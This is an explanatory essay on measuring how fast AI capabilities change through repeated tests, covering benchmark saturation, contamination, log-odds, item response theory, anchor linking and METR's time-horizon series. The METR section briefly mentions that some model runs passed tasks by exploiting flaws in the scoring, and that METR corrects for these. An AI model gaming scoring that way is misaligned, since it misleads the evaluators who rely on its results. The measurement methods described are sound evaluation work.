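# Measuring the rate of change in AI capabilities from repeated tests of the same tasks

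## What it means to repeat a test on changing AI systems

Repeated testing is the most direct way to measure how fast AI abilities are changing. Researchers test AI systems on a set of tasks, test later systems on the same tasks or tasks of the same kind, and compare the scores. Governments have tracked schoolchildren's progress this way for decades. Testing AI raises two problems that school testing mostly avoids. An AI system may have been trained on the questions, and a company can replace the system behind a product without changing the product's name.

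### Models, benchmarks and scores

A model is a trained AI system. Most models that researchers test today are large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and produce text, computer code or actions such as filling in a web form. Training sets a long list of numbers called the model's weights, and as long as these stay the same, it is for most purposes the same model.

Companies sell access to AI models by name, but the same name does not always refer to the same system. A snapshot is a version that its maker says will not change. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* says that every Claude model ID refers to a snapshot and that an updated version gets a new ID. It adds that the systems around the model's weights, such as safety filters, can still change, which occasionally alters the model's behaviour slightly. Other firms may also serve the same model in a cruder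 form, for instance with rounded weights. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, therefore advises testers to compare a small first run with published scores before they trust the rest of their results.

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule. The simplest kind is a multiple-choice test, where the score is the percentage of right answers and blind guessing among four options earns about 25%. When a task has many possible good answers, a grader marks each answer against a list of criteria. The grader is often another language model, and the International Network wants testers to check its marks against human marks on a sample. The score depends on the rule as well as the questions. If a model gets ten attempts at a task and one works, it passes under a rule that counts any success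 but scores 10% under a rule that averages the attempts.

The frontier is the best performance of any model available at a given date. Most claims about the pace of AI are about the frontier, so they concern what someone with the best tool could get done. Cheaper and weaker models trail the frontier. Whether the gap is the same in every subject is an open question, according to *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

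### What can distort a score

A test is saturated when the best models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering subjects from history to genetics. About 6.5% of its questions contain errors, which Lee says prevents a model from scoring much above 93% without cheating. Once the best models score just below that ceiling, the test will show almost no progress even if the models keep improving. Scores can also level off when the top models bunch together well below the ceiling. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) calls this stagnation. It can result from noisy scoring, faulty questions, or a real limit that the next kind of model will pass.

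Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. A contaminated score partly reflects memory. Epoch AI publishes logs of its test runs but makes visitors solve a puzzle before reading them, because an automated program that copied the logs could put the questions into a later model's training data.

Elicitation is what a tester does to get a model's best performance, through the wording of the prompt, the tools, the number of attempts and the computing budget. A model that gets a long multiplication wrong without tools may get it right if the tester lets it write and run a short program. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that the software that gives a model its task and carries out its actions can also change the score substantially, even when the model and the benchmark stay the same. Elicitation affects measured rates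 of change as well as single scores. The UK government's AI Security Institute has reported that raising the cap on computing changes how fast frontier capabilities appear to advance.

Keeping the prompts and tools fixed along with the questions can understate a newer model's capabilities, because a prompt that suited a model of 2023 may suit its successor badly. The International Network says that the marking should always stay the same, but that whether the prompts should stay the same depends on whether the tester wants to compare behaviour under identical instructions or the best that each model can do.

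A verifiable task is one whose result someone can check quickly and reliably, often with a program. Sorting a spreadsheet by date is verifiable, but advice to a shop owner on whether to open a second branch can't be checked for several years, if at all. Benchmarks consist mostly of verifiable tasks because easy marking makes a test easier to repeat. Much paid work is harder to check, so a measured rate of progress applies primarily to the kind of task in the test. Lee expects the gap between the abilities that researchers can measure and those that people care about to widen as models take on longer work.

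### Four ways to repeat a test

Researchers can give new models the same questions they gave earlier ones to measure how much more of a particular body of work models can now do. Since only the model has changed, a difference in the score ought to come from the model. The National Academies' *Setting New Standards* (2017) traces this principle to the researcher Albert Beaton's maxim, "When measuring change, do not change the measure," and calls it a guiding rule of the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), the long-running US programme of school tests.

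*The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988) describes results that suggested reading had fallen substantially among 9-year-olds and 17-year-olds but improved slightly among 13-year-olds. It is hard to think of anything that would explain such a pattern in children's actual reading ability, and the programme's staff examined the assessment itself. To avoid a repeat, officials planned a series of studies to validate the way the test was run (Education Week, 1988). An unexpected jump or drop in an AI score is likewise a reason to check the test.

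But fixed questions become less useful over time because they leak, models reach the maximum score, and the work they represent goes out of date. So researchers also give new models fresh questions of the same kind, to learn whether models have become better at, say, chemistry problems in general or only at the hundred problems in the old set. The US standards agency NIST uses the term "generalized accuracy" for performance beyond the particular questions asked. Generalized accuracy can differ from accuracy on the questions themselves, and the trade publication Executive Gov reported that, under the agency's guidance, it needs to be calculated separately.

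New questions may be easier or harder than the old ones, and a change in difficulty looks the same as a change in ability. One remedy is to carry over some of the old questions as anchor items, which put both sets on one scale. Another, which requires more testing, is to run two complete tests side by side. In *Measuring Change in a Changing World*, a paper for the board that governs NAEP, Ho (2022) gives his highest grade to a design that runs both the old and the new version at both dates, so that the trend can still be measured if the two versions turn out not to match. Ho compares the task to measuring inflation. Statisticians dropped the rotary phone from the basket of goods when people stopped buying it, and they don't need its current price to measure inflation today. On this view, a test has to support comparisons only within a moving window, which he puts at four to eight years for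 schools. The window for AI is presumably much shorter.

NAEP has both kinds of test, one with fixed content and one that changes with the curriculum. The National Assessment Governing Board notes that their trend lines do not quite match in the years both tests cover. Two AI benchmarks in the same subject can likewise give different rates of change.

Another design repeats the test on whatever model a company currently offers under a given product name. OpenAI's "chat-latest" points to the model that ChatGPT currently uses, and OpenAI's *Changelog* records replacements on August 6, October 7 and November 24, 2026. Google has "latest" names that work in the same way. The instructions given to the model can change too. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the company periodically rewrites the standing instructions that its Claude apps give the model at the start of each conversation,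 and that these changes do not affect customers who connect to the model directly. Retesting under one name therefore shows how the product has changed for its users between tests. This is the right test for a school that has bought a subscription, but it is a poor guide to the frontier, because the company may be replacing the model with a cheaper one rather than a better one.

The last design keeps the model fixed and asks people to judge it again. If a frozen snapshot gave satisfactory answers two years ago and the same people now find such answers poor, their standard has most likely changed. Psychologists have long known this problem from questionnaires. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* describes how, in 1979, Howard and colleagues met a group who rated themselves as more dogmatic after a programme meant to make them less so, although in interviews they said the programme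 was beneficial. Howard's explanation was that the participants had changed their idea of what counts as dogmatic. Howard's remedy was to have people rate their earlier selves again at the end, by their new standard. The equivalent for AI is to have the same judges rate old and new answers on the same day.

Companies retire old models, which makes it harder to repeat tests on them. In *Clarification needed*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a customer quotes the company's notice that the August 2025 snapshot of GPT-5 will shut down on December 10, 2026. After that, anyone who wants its work judged again will have to rely on saved answers.

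People often confuse these last two designs in conversation. When a user complains that a chatbot has become worse since last year, the company may have changed the product, or the user may have come to expect more. Someone who retests the product can't tell which happened without also checking whether the user's standard has changed.

### Level, rate and acceleration

In a hypothetical example, a benchmark's 100 tasks stay the same for four successive years, and the best model available each year scores 16, 24, 36 and then 54.

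| Year | Score | Gain on the year before | Change in the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | | |
| 2 | 24 | 8 | |
| 3 | 36 | 12 | +4 |
| 4 | 54 | 18 | +6 |

The level of ability in year 4 is 54, and the rate of change over the last year is 18 points a year. The rate rose by 4 points and then by 6, so progress has been accelerating. Level, rate and acceleration can each change without the others. If the score in year 5 were 66, the gain would be only 12 points and progress would have slowed, but the model would still be better than any before it. "AI is slowing down" and "AI is better than ever" would both be true, and a fair number of arguments about AI progress come from treating such claims as contradictory.

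Estimating a level takes one score, a rate takes two, and a change in the rate takes three, with more uncertainty at each step. Suppose the 100 tasks are a random draw from a larger pool and the chance errors in each year's score are independent. The score of 54 then has a standard error, the typical size of the error from chance, of about 5 points. The standard error is about 7 points for the gain of 18 and about 12 for the final 6-point rise in the gain, twice the size of the rise. Using the same tasks each year shrinks the errors in the gains somewhat, but the change in the gain is still the least certain of the three. A test can therefore show beyond reasonable doubt that models improved without settling whether the improvement sped up.

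Whether progress is accelerating also depends on the unit. Each score in the table is exactly one and a half times the one before, so the yearly gain grows when measured in points but stays at 50% when measured as a percentage of the previous score. The two measures also lead to different projections. Another 18 points a year would bring the score to 72 in year 5 and 90 in year 6. Another 50% a year would bring it to 81 in year 5 and more than 121 in year 6. The test has only 100 tasks, so 50% growth can't continue that long, however much the models improve.

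### Why a rate matters for decisions that must last

Someone choosing a tool to use now needs to know only the current level, but an examination board also needs to know how fast the score is changing. Suppose that in year 3 of the invented series, the board sets an exam made up of the 64 tasks that the best model still fails, hoping that students will have to do them unaided. A year later, the best model can do at least 18 of them. If the board has to use the exam until year 5, the best model will be able to do at least 36 of the tasks by then under one of the projections above, and at least 45 under the other.

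People who design training courses have the same problem with a longer delay, because students who start a three-year course now will look for work alongside the models of three years from now. Legislators have it too, because a rule that applies to any system above a certain score may cover no systems when it passes and nearly all of them before its first revision.

Over such periods, acceleration starts to dominate. If the level today is L, the current rate is r points a year and the rate grows by a points each year, then the level after t years is roughly L + rt + ½at², as long as scores stay clear of the test's maximum. After five years, an error of 3 in r puts the forecast out by 15 points, while the same error in a puts it out by 37.5. Acceleration therefore matters most to a rule meant to last five years, but it is also what repeated tests measure worst. An official who cannot tell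 whether a is 0 or 3 has a good reason to write an early review date into the rule.

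## The statistics of turning test scores into a rate of change

Percentage points are a poor unit for measuring a rate of change. A model that improves from 50% to 59% on a benchmark cuts its failures from 50 in every 100 tasks to 41, while one that improves from 90% to 99% cuts them from 10 to 1. Both gain 9 points, but people who have to fix the failures will notice a much bigger difference in the second model.

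### Log-odds, floors and ceilings

Statisticians often use log-odds instead. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a score of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. The log-odds is the natural logarithm of the odds, or ln(p / (1 − p)) for a score of p. It is 0 at a score of 50%, negative below and positive above, with no upper or lower limit.

| Change in score | Gain in points | Log-odds before | Log-odds after | Gain in log-odds |
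|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 30% | 20 | −2.20 | −0.85 | 1.35 |
| 50% to 70% | 20 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 90% to 97% | 7 | 2.20 | 3.48 | 1.28 |

On this scale, 7 points near the top are worth more than 20 points in the middle.

Suppose a model's log-odds on some benchmark start at −4 and rise by 1 every year. The scores will be 2%, 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. Someone who looks only at the percentages will see a slow start, then gains of up to 23 points a year, then a plateau, even though the log-odds rose at a constant rate. The slow start is a floor effect and the plateau is a ceiling effect. The invented scores of 16%, 24%, 36% and 54%, which grew by 50% a year, do accelerate in log-odds, with yearly gains of 0.51, 0.58 and 0.74.

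Converting scores to log-odds can't correct for saturation, because it magnifies errors along with gains. On a test of 100 questions, one more right answer adds 0.04 to the log-odds at a score of 50% and 0.42 at 97%, so a single faulty question can look like half a year's progress when scores are near 100%. The log-odds are also infinite for a perfect score.

A test's real floor may also be above 0%, and its real ceiling below 100%. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) corrects for this on the coding benchmark WeirdML V2 by subtracting the guessing rate from the score and dividing by the difference between the highest attainable score and the guessing rate. On a four-option test with a ceiling of 93.5%, this correction increases the change in log-odds for a rise from 80% to 90% from 0.81 to 1.52.

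### Separating the model from the test

A score of 30% may come from a weak model or from hard questions. Item response theory estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker on the same scale, so researchers can tell the two explanations apart. *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025), a textbook chapter on how testing programmes maintain their scales, describes a simple version that Georg Rasch proposed in 1960.

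Rasch's model says that the log-odds of a right answer are θ − b, where θ (theta) is the test-taker's ability and b is the question's difficulty. When the two are equal, the log-odds are 0 and the chance of success is 50%. But some questions separate strong test-takers from weak ones more sharply than others, so the two-parameter model multiplies the difference by a number a, the question's discrimination:

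ln(P / (1 − P)) = a(θ − b)

Taking the exponential of both sides gives P / (1 − P) = e^(a(θ − b)), and solving for P gives

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))) = σ(a(θ − b)).

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. If a is large, the chance of success climbs from low to high over a narrow range of ability. If a is near 0, strong and weak models do about equally well. A negative a means that stronger models do worse, which may be due to an error in the answer key.

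Here are three invented questions and two models, an old one with ability 0 and a new one with ability 1.

| Question | b | a | Old model's chance | New model's chance | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | −2 | 1 | 88% | 95% | 7 |
| Medium | 0 | 2 | 50% | 88% | 38 |
| Hard | 2 | 1 | 12% | 27% | 15 |

The same improvement in ability raises the score by 7 points on a test full of easy questions and by 38 on a test full of medium-difficulty ones. As a result, two benchmarks in the same subject can give very different rates of change in points for the same pair of models.

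In practice, researchers see only right and wrong answers and have to estimate ability from them. Suppose a model gets the easy and medium questions right and the hard one wrong. If its ability were 0, the probability of that pattern would be 0.88 × 0.50 × 0.88, or 0.39. With an ability of 1 it would be 0.61, and with an ability of 2 it would be 0.48. The most likely ability is just over 1. Suppose another model gets the easy and hard questions right but the medium one wrong. It also has two right answers out of three, but its most likely ability is 0, because the medium question has twice the discrimination of the others and so counts double. Moses warns that such weights are harder to explain than a plain total and may not match the importance the test's designers gave to each topic.

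This method fails for a model that gets everything right, because a higher ability always fits that pattern better and so the estimate has no upper limit. NAEP, the US programme of school tests, had this problem in 1984. Many pupils answered every question correctly and others did worse than chance, so the programme had to abandon its planned method (Haertel, 2016, *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments*). One remedy is to start with an assumed spread of abilities and adjust it using the answers. This gives every test-taker a finite estimate but pulls extreme estimates towards the average. For AI, the pull is probably strongest on the newest models, which matter most for the rate.

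AI benchmarks also provide less data than school tests. NAEP can estimate a question's difficulty from thousands of pupils, while an AI benchmark may have results from a few dozen models, and every question adds two unknowns. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) cites simulations of this problem as a reason to check whether the estimates can be recovered at all. Epoch AI used the two-parameter model to combine several mathematics benchmarks and penalised extreme values, so that 95% of the discriminations fell within a factor of 10 of the median. A more complex model doesn't obviously solve the problem. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) tried versions with one to four parameters per question and found no consistent pattern as the number grew.

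The ability scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 5 to every θ and every b, for example, changes none of the predictions. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting a = 1 and b = 0 for one question of median difficulty, then rescaled it so that Claude Sonnet 3.5 got 130 and GPT-5 got 150. Because the zero is arbitrary, these scores don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more able. Stretching or shifting the scale preserves the relative size of gains, so a steady trend stays steady. A nonlinear change to the scale would alter their relative size, and Moses notes that it is harder to defend treating equal steps in θ as equal amounts of ability under the two-parameter model than under Rasch's. A finding that θ is accelerating therefore depends partly on the model that defines θ.

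What θ measures is also uncertain. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) studied related methods that extract a few underlying capabilities from many benchmark scores, and found that these capabilities are often proxies for model size. The estimates still have some use, because larger models tend to perform better, but a rise in "mathematical ability" extracted this way may be weak evidence of improvement in mathematics specifically.

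### Linking an old test to a new one

Questions that two tests share, called anchor items, can be used to put both tests on the same scale. The SAT, a US college admission test, was already using them in 1941. Suppose an old and a new AI benchmark share ten questions, and researchers estimate question difficulty and model ability separately for each benchmark. The shared questions have an average difficulty of 0.2 on the old scale and −0.6 on the new one. This difference should come from the scales, so adding 0.8 to every ability on the new scale should convert it to the old one. If the best old model has an ability of 1.0 on the old scale and the best new model has 1.0 on the new scale, the real gain is 0.8. The scales may also have units of different sizes. According to *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026), the usual solution is to find the straight-line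 conversion that best matches the shared questions' curves, which show the chance of a correct answer at each level of ability.

Suppose two of the ten anchor questions leaked into the new models' training data, and each looks 2 units easier as a result. The average difficulty of the anchors in the new fit falls to −1.0, so the adjustment and the measured gain both grow to 1.2. The leak inflates the measured rate of progress by half, even though no model had seen most of the questions on the new test. An anchor can also become harder, for example if it asks about "the current version" of some program, and the measured gain is then too small.

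Testers can look for anchor questions whose difficulty has changed more than the rest. Haertel reports that in 1994, NAEP found three of its 195 long-term reading questions that seemed to work differently and treated them as new. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compares translated versions of AI benchmarks, and its anchors are the quarter of questions whose rank varied least between languages. Anchors don't have to be perfectly stable, and *Bayesian Consensus Calibration* calls exact stability unrealistic. But if all the anchors leaked, their difficulty would shift together, so none would stand out and the shift would look like progress.

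Unlike schools, AI testers can give both the old test and the new one to a model snapshot from two years ago. The snapshot has not changed since then, and taking the first test does not affect its answers on the second. The two tests then need no questions in common. Using several old models from different companies is still wise. One of the requirements Moses lists for treating scores from two tests as interchangeable is that the conversion between them should be the same whichever group of test-takers researchers use to estimate it. That requirement would fail if only one company's models had been trained on the old questions.

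### The reading anomaly

NAEP learned how unreliable a trend can be from its 1986 reading test, which seemed to show that scores had fallen steeply among 9- and 17-year-olds in just two years. NAEP's director, Archie Lapointe, thought that if the drops were real, everybody would have noticed. *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988) reported that officials asked test publishers and state testing offices whether other tests showed similar drops, and were told that they did not. Officials also considered whether the Challenger space shuttle explosion had upset pupils who took the test that day, but this did not lead to an explanation.

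A panel of experts then blamed the declines on changes in the test's design and administration. The 1986 test took place 22 days earlier in the year than the 1984 one and asked pupils more questions about their background. *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* (Rothman, 1988) reports that one panel member, the reading researcher Jeanne Chall, dissented, arguing that the declines were real and that a move away from phonics might have hurt weaker readers. The chairman, Edward Haertel, answered that changes in curriculum "just don't happen that fast".

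To settle the question, NAEP gave the 1984 and 1986 versions of the test to samples of pupils side by side in 1988. *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (Rothman, 1990) reported that the results suggested only a slight decline in 1986, at all three ages, and a return to the 1984 level in 1988. Much of the apparent collapse probably came from changes in how the old questions were presented. Some had moved to another place in the booklet, and the questions around them were different. *Statistical and Psychometric Issues in the Measurement of Educational Achievement Trends* (Zwick, 1992) attributes the drop "in part" to these changes in order and context. Nobody ever accounted for all of it, and NAEP never reported the 1986 reading results.

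The 1990 report on the affair ended with Beaton's maxim about not changing the measure. It also recommended that new questions count towards the long-term trend only after NAEP has used them in two assessments in a row.

AI testers routinely change more than the order of the questions between tests. But AI scores change much faster than children's reading scores. A distortion of a few points, which is larger than two years of change in a school system, may therefore leave the measured rate of AI progress roughly right, though it could still make an estimate of acceleration badly wrong.

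### Chance errors and paired tests

Even a perfectly stable test gives scores with some chance error, because its questions are only a sample of those it could have included. For a score of p on n independent questions, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). A score of 80% on 100 questions has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points, so its 95% interval runs from about 72% to 88%. Halving the error takes four times as many questions. If the questions come in groups, such as five about the same passage, the true standard error is usually larger than the formula gives.

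Suppose an old model scores 80% and a new one 88%. If they answered two separate sets of 100 questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 5.2 points, and the 8-point gap could easily be luck. But if both answered the same 100 questions, treating the scores as independent discards information. Most questions are easy for both models or hard for both, and these don't help us judge which model is better.

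McNemar's test uses only the questions on which the two models disagree. Suppose that on a 100-question test, both models solve the same 79 questions and miss the same 11, while the new model alone solves 9 and the old model alone solves 1. If the models were equally good, each of the ten disagreements would be equally likely to favor either model. The chance of a split at least as lopsided as 9 to 1, in either direction, would be about 2%, so the improvement is probably real. The same totals, 88 and 80, could also come from 14 questions that only the new model solves and 6 that only the old one does. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 12% of the time, so it is much weaker evidence. Readers can't run this test from the two totals alone, so it helps to publish the results for each question.

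McNemar's test doesn't account for every source of variation. A model may answer the same question differently on a second run, and repeated runs can measure how much. A better prompt may also help one model more than the other, and a small p-value doesn't rule that out.

### From a doubling time to yearly growth

Percentage growth makes sense for quantities with a natural zero, such as time or money. One such quantity is a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes with a stated probability, where length is the working time a skilled human needs. A quantity that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) a year, so a doubling time of 7 months means growth by a factor of about 3.3 a year, and a doubling time of 3.6 months means a factor of about 10.

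Halving the doubling time squares the yearly growth factor. Starting from one hour, two years of growth leads to about 11 hours at the slower of these rates and about 100 hours at the faster one. Modest errors in the doubling time matter too. If we know only that it lies between 3.1 and 4.1 months, yearly growth could be anywhere from 7.6 to 14.6 times.

Researchers usually estimate a doubling time by plotting the logarithm of the quantity against the date, which turns steady doubling into a straight line. Epoch AI does this with time horizons. If the natural logarithm rises by s a year, the doubling time in months is 12 × 0.693 / s, so a slope of 1.19 gives 7 months. The slope depends on which models go into the fit. Epoch AI tried several selections, such as only the models that beat every earlier one, or only the main numbered releases of three companies. It also filled in values for the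 days between releases, because otherwise a busier release schedule can look like faster progress.

### Scales built from rated demands

Item response theory estimates difficulty from the models' answers, so when researchers add a new model, they have to refit everything, and the scores of older models can change. This happens with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. An alternative is to rate what each question demands without using any model's answers.

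ADeLe (Annotated-Demand-Levels) does this on 18 dimensions, such as spatial reasoning and knowledge of the natural sciences. Each dimension has written descriptions of its levels, from 0 to 5 and above. For most kinds of knowledge, level 1 is what people learn in elementary school, level 3 is high school and level 5 is graduate study. A language model rated 16,108 questions from 20 existing benchmarks against these descriptions, and the developers checked its ratings against human ones on a subset. To score a model on one dimension, the developers take the questions that demand at least as much of that dimension as of any other, and fit a curve of success against level. The model's score is the level at which it succeeds half the time. Adding a model doesn't change the ratings, so the old scores stay the same, and each score corresponds to a description of the work.

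The scale has no maximum in principle, but no question in the first version is rated above 5, so scores beyond that are extrapolations. The questions are text only, and models answer them without tools. The scoring is also crude when a question draws on several dimensions. A question at level 5 on one dimension and level 2 on the rest counts the same, for that dimension, as a question at level 5 on all of them. If a model fails a mainly mathematical question because it lacks a fact about chemistry, the failure lowers its mathematics score.

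The spacing of the levels also makes it hard to measure a rate. On the Volume dimension, which tracks how long a task would take a competent person, each step above the lowest levels is a tenfold increase in time. The other dimensions have no such unit, so half a level a year could be fast in one part of the scale and slow in another. Early intelligence tests had the same problem. In 1905 Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon sorted their tests by the age of child they were meant for, and admitted that this gave only a ranking. According to Moses, Louis Thurstone put the same questions on a continuous scale twenty years later and found them bunched together in some ranges and scarce in others.

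## Timed software tasks: the METR time-horizon series

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, uses time horizons to compare AI models from different years. Its tasks are mostly in software, and its main measure is the 50% horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. METR has estimated it for models going back to 2019, and its chart of the results has become the best-known picture of the pace of AI progress. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calling it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

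### How METR measures a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, began with 170 tasks. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a person a few seconds. Finding a simple fact on Wikipedia takes about a minute, and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes. At the long end, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes about 8 hours. Most of the tasks longer than a minute come from a collection called HCAST, and seven machine-learning research tasks come from another, RE-Bench. A program scores every task.

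METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. If three engineers finish a task in 40, 60 and 90 minutes and a fourth gives up, the task's length is the cube root of 40 × 60 × 90, or 60 minutes. Of 558 human attempts at the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, only 286 succeeded. The researchers had no human times for 21 tasks, so they estimated those lengths themselves.

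Next, testers give the model the same tasks, along with software that lets it use tools. The model attempted each task about eight times in the 2025 paper, and METR now uses six runs. Each run either passes or fails. If a task has a graded score, a run passes when it reaches a level that represents human performance. METR also looks for runs in which the model passed by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, and corrects those results.

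METR then fits a logistic curve to the passes and failures:

p = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The formula has the same form as the two-parameter model of item response theory, with the logarithm of human time in place of the question's difficulty. Adding a new model therefore leaves the old scores unchanged, as with ADeLe's ratings.

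Suppose a model passes 75% of its runs on 15-minute tasks and 25% on 4-hour tasks. Its log-odds of success are 1.10 at 15 minutes and −1.10 at 4 hours. Under the formula, log-odds fall linearly with the logarithm of task length, so they reach zero, a 50% chance of success, halfway between the two lengths on a logarithmic scale. That point is √(15 × 240) = 60 minutes, so the model's 50% horizon is one hour. β is the fall in log-odds, 2.20, divided by the rise in ln t, which is ln 16 or 2.77, giving 0.79.

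The same curve gives an 80% horizon. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so β(ln h − ln t) = ln 4, which gives t = h × (1/4)^(1/β), or about 10 minutes for this model. The gap between the model's two horizons is typical of METR's 2025 data, in which 80% horizons were 4 to 6 times shorter than 50% horizons.

METR then plots the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. If one model has a horizon of 1 hour and another released 14 months later has a horizon of 4 hours, the horizon has doubled twice, so the doubling time is 7 months. To estimate the margin of error, METR randomly resamples its task families, tasks and runs thousands of times and repeats the calculation each time.

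### What a two-hour horizon means

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long the model works. Models are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where the group keeps its current estimates. The page also explains that a 50% success rate is an average over tasks that differ a lot. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

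METR's task times reflect how long the work takes someone new to the project. Kwa and colleagues tested models on real changes to METR's own software, which took contractors 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The models did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would. A two-hour task is therefore closer to what a new hire does in two hours than to what an experienced colleague does.

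People can't safely hand every task shorter than two hours to a model with a two-hour horizon. In METR's reply to common misreadings, one of the paper's main authors points out that some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. METR can't measure horizons at such rates. Measuring a 99% horizon would take roughly 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, and far fewer than 1% of them could be faulty.

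### The seven-month trend

In the 2025 paper, the horizon grew from 2 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 to about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025. It doubled about every 7 months (207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days). The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days, so the choice of success rate made almost no difference to the trend.

METR was more confident in the slope of the trend than in any single horizon. If the sample includes unusually easy one-hour tasks, every model's horizon is overestimated, but the ratio between an old model's horizon and a new one's changes much less.

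Models did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those with limited resources or a changing environment, than on tidier tasks of the same length. But performance improved at a similar rate on both. The model o3 lay well above the long-run trend line (p = 0.006), which was an early sign of acceleration.

### How new tasks changed the measured rate

In January 2026 METR revised its test, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and changing 53, for a new total of 228. The number of tasks that take 8 hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also switched to different software for running the tests. It then re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models previously tested. Some of the others were no longer available, and some had been too far from the frontier to affect the trend.

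For the trend since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, which raised yearly growth from about 4.6 times to 6.9 times. For the trend since 2024, it fell from 109 days to 89, which raised yearly growth from about 10 times to 17 times. Most of the models behind the old and new trends were the same, so much of the increase must have come from the change in measurement. The estimates below, in minutes, illustrate this.

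| Model | Old test | New test | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Horizon estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, which made the trend line steeper. In the 986 days between the first version of GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled 5.7 times on the old test and 6.5 times on the new one. Calculated from those two models alone, the doubling time would fall from 172 days to 151. The rest of the change came from the models in between and from differences in which models METR included.

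The new software explains little of the change. METR ran three models on the new tasks with both the old and the new software and got nearly identical horizons. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, since it had no rigid rule for selecting them. The same problem led NAEP's experts to insist on keeping the measure fixed, though METR had the advantage that it could give old models the new test.

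The new figure of 131 days lies just inside the old 95% interval of 129 to 211 days. This offers limited reassurance, because the interval describes how far the result might move with an entirely new set of tasks, and most of the tasks were the same. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, the figure METR had reached by adding later models to the 2025 series. This is only a partial check, because METR carried over the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

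METR had timed people successfully on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the lengths of the other 26. Tom Cunningham, a researcher at METR, has pointed out that a systematic error in these lengths could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. If the frontier horizon rises from 1 hour to 8 hours in a year, it has doubled three times, or once every 4 months. But if the 8-hour tasks really take 4 hours, it has doubled only twice, or once every 6 months. The same mistake would affect the six-year trend much less, because it would remove only one of the nearly 14 doublings between 2 seconds and 8 hours.

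I would therefore treat the January revision as a better estimate of recent horizons and as weak evidence that progress had sped up. The old test already showed a shorter doubling time since 2024 than since 2019. The new test shows a larger difference, but the task lengths that matter for the newest models are mostly guesses.

### Running out of long tasks

By early 2026 the best models could complete most of the tasks in the new test. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour estimate literally, because the test was nearly saturated. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the series in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

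Small choices in the analysis matter more near the ceiling. On March 3, METR removed a penalty term that had made all its curves slightly too shallow, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Later that month, METR tried other reasonable curves in a research note (METR, 2026). These lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised 80% horizons by up to 100%.

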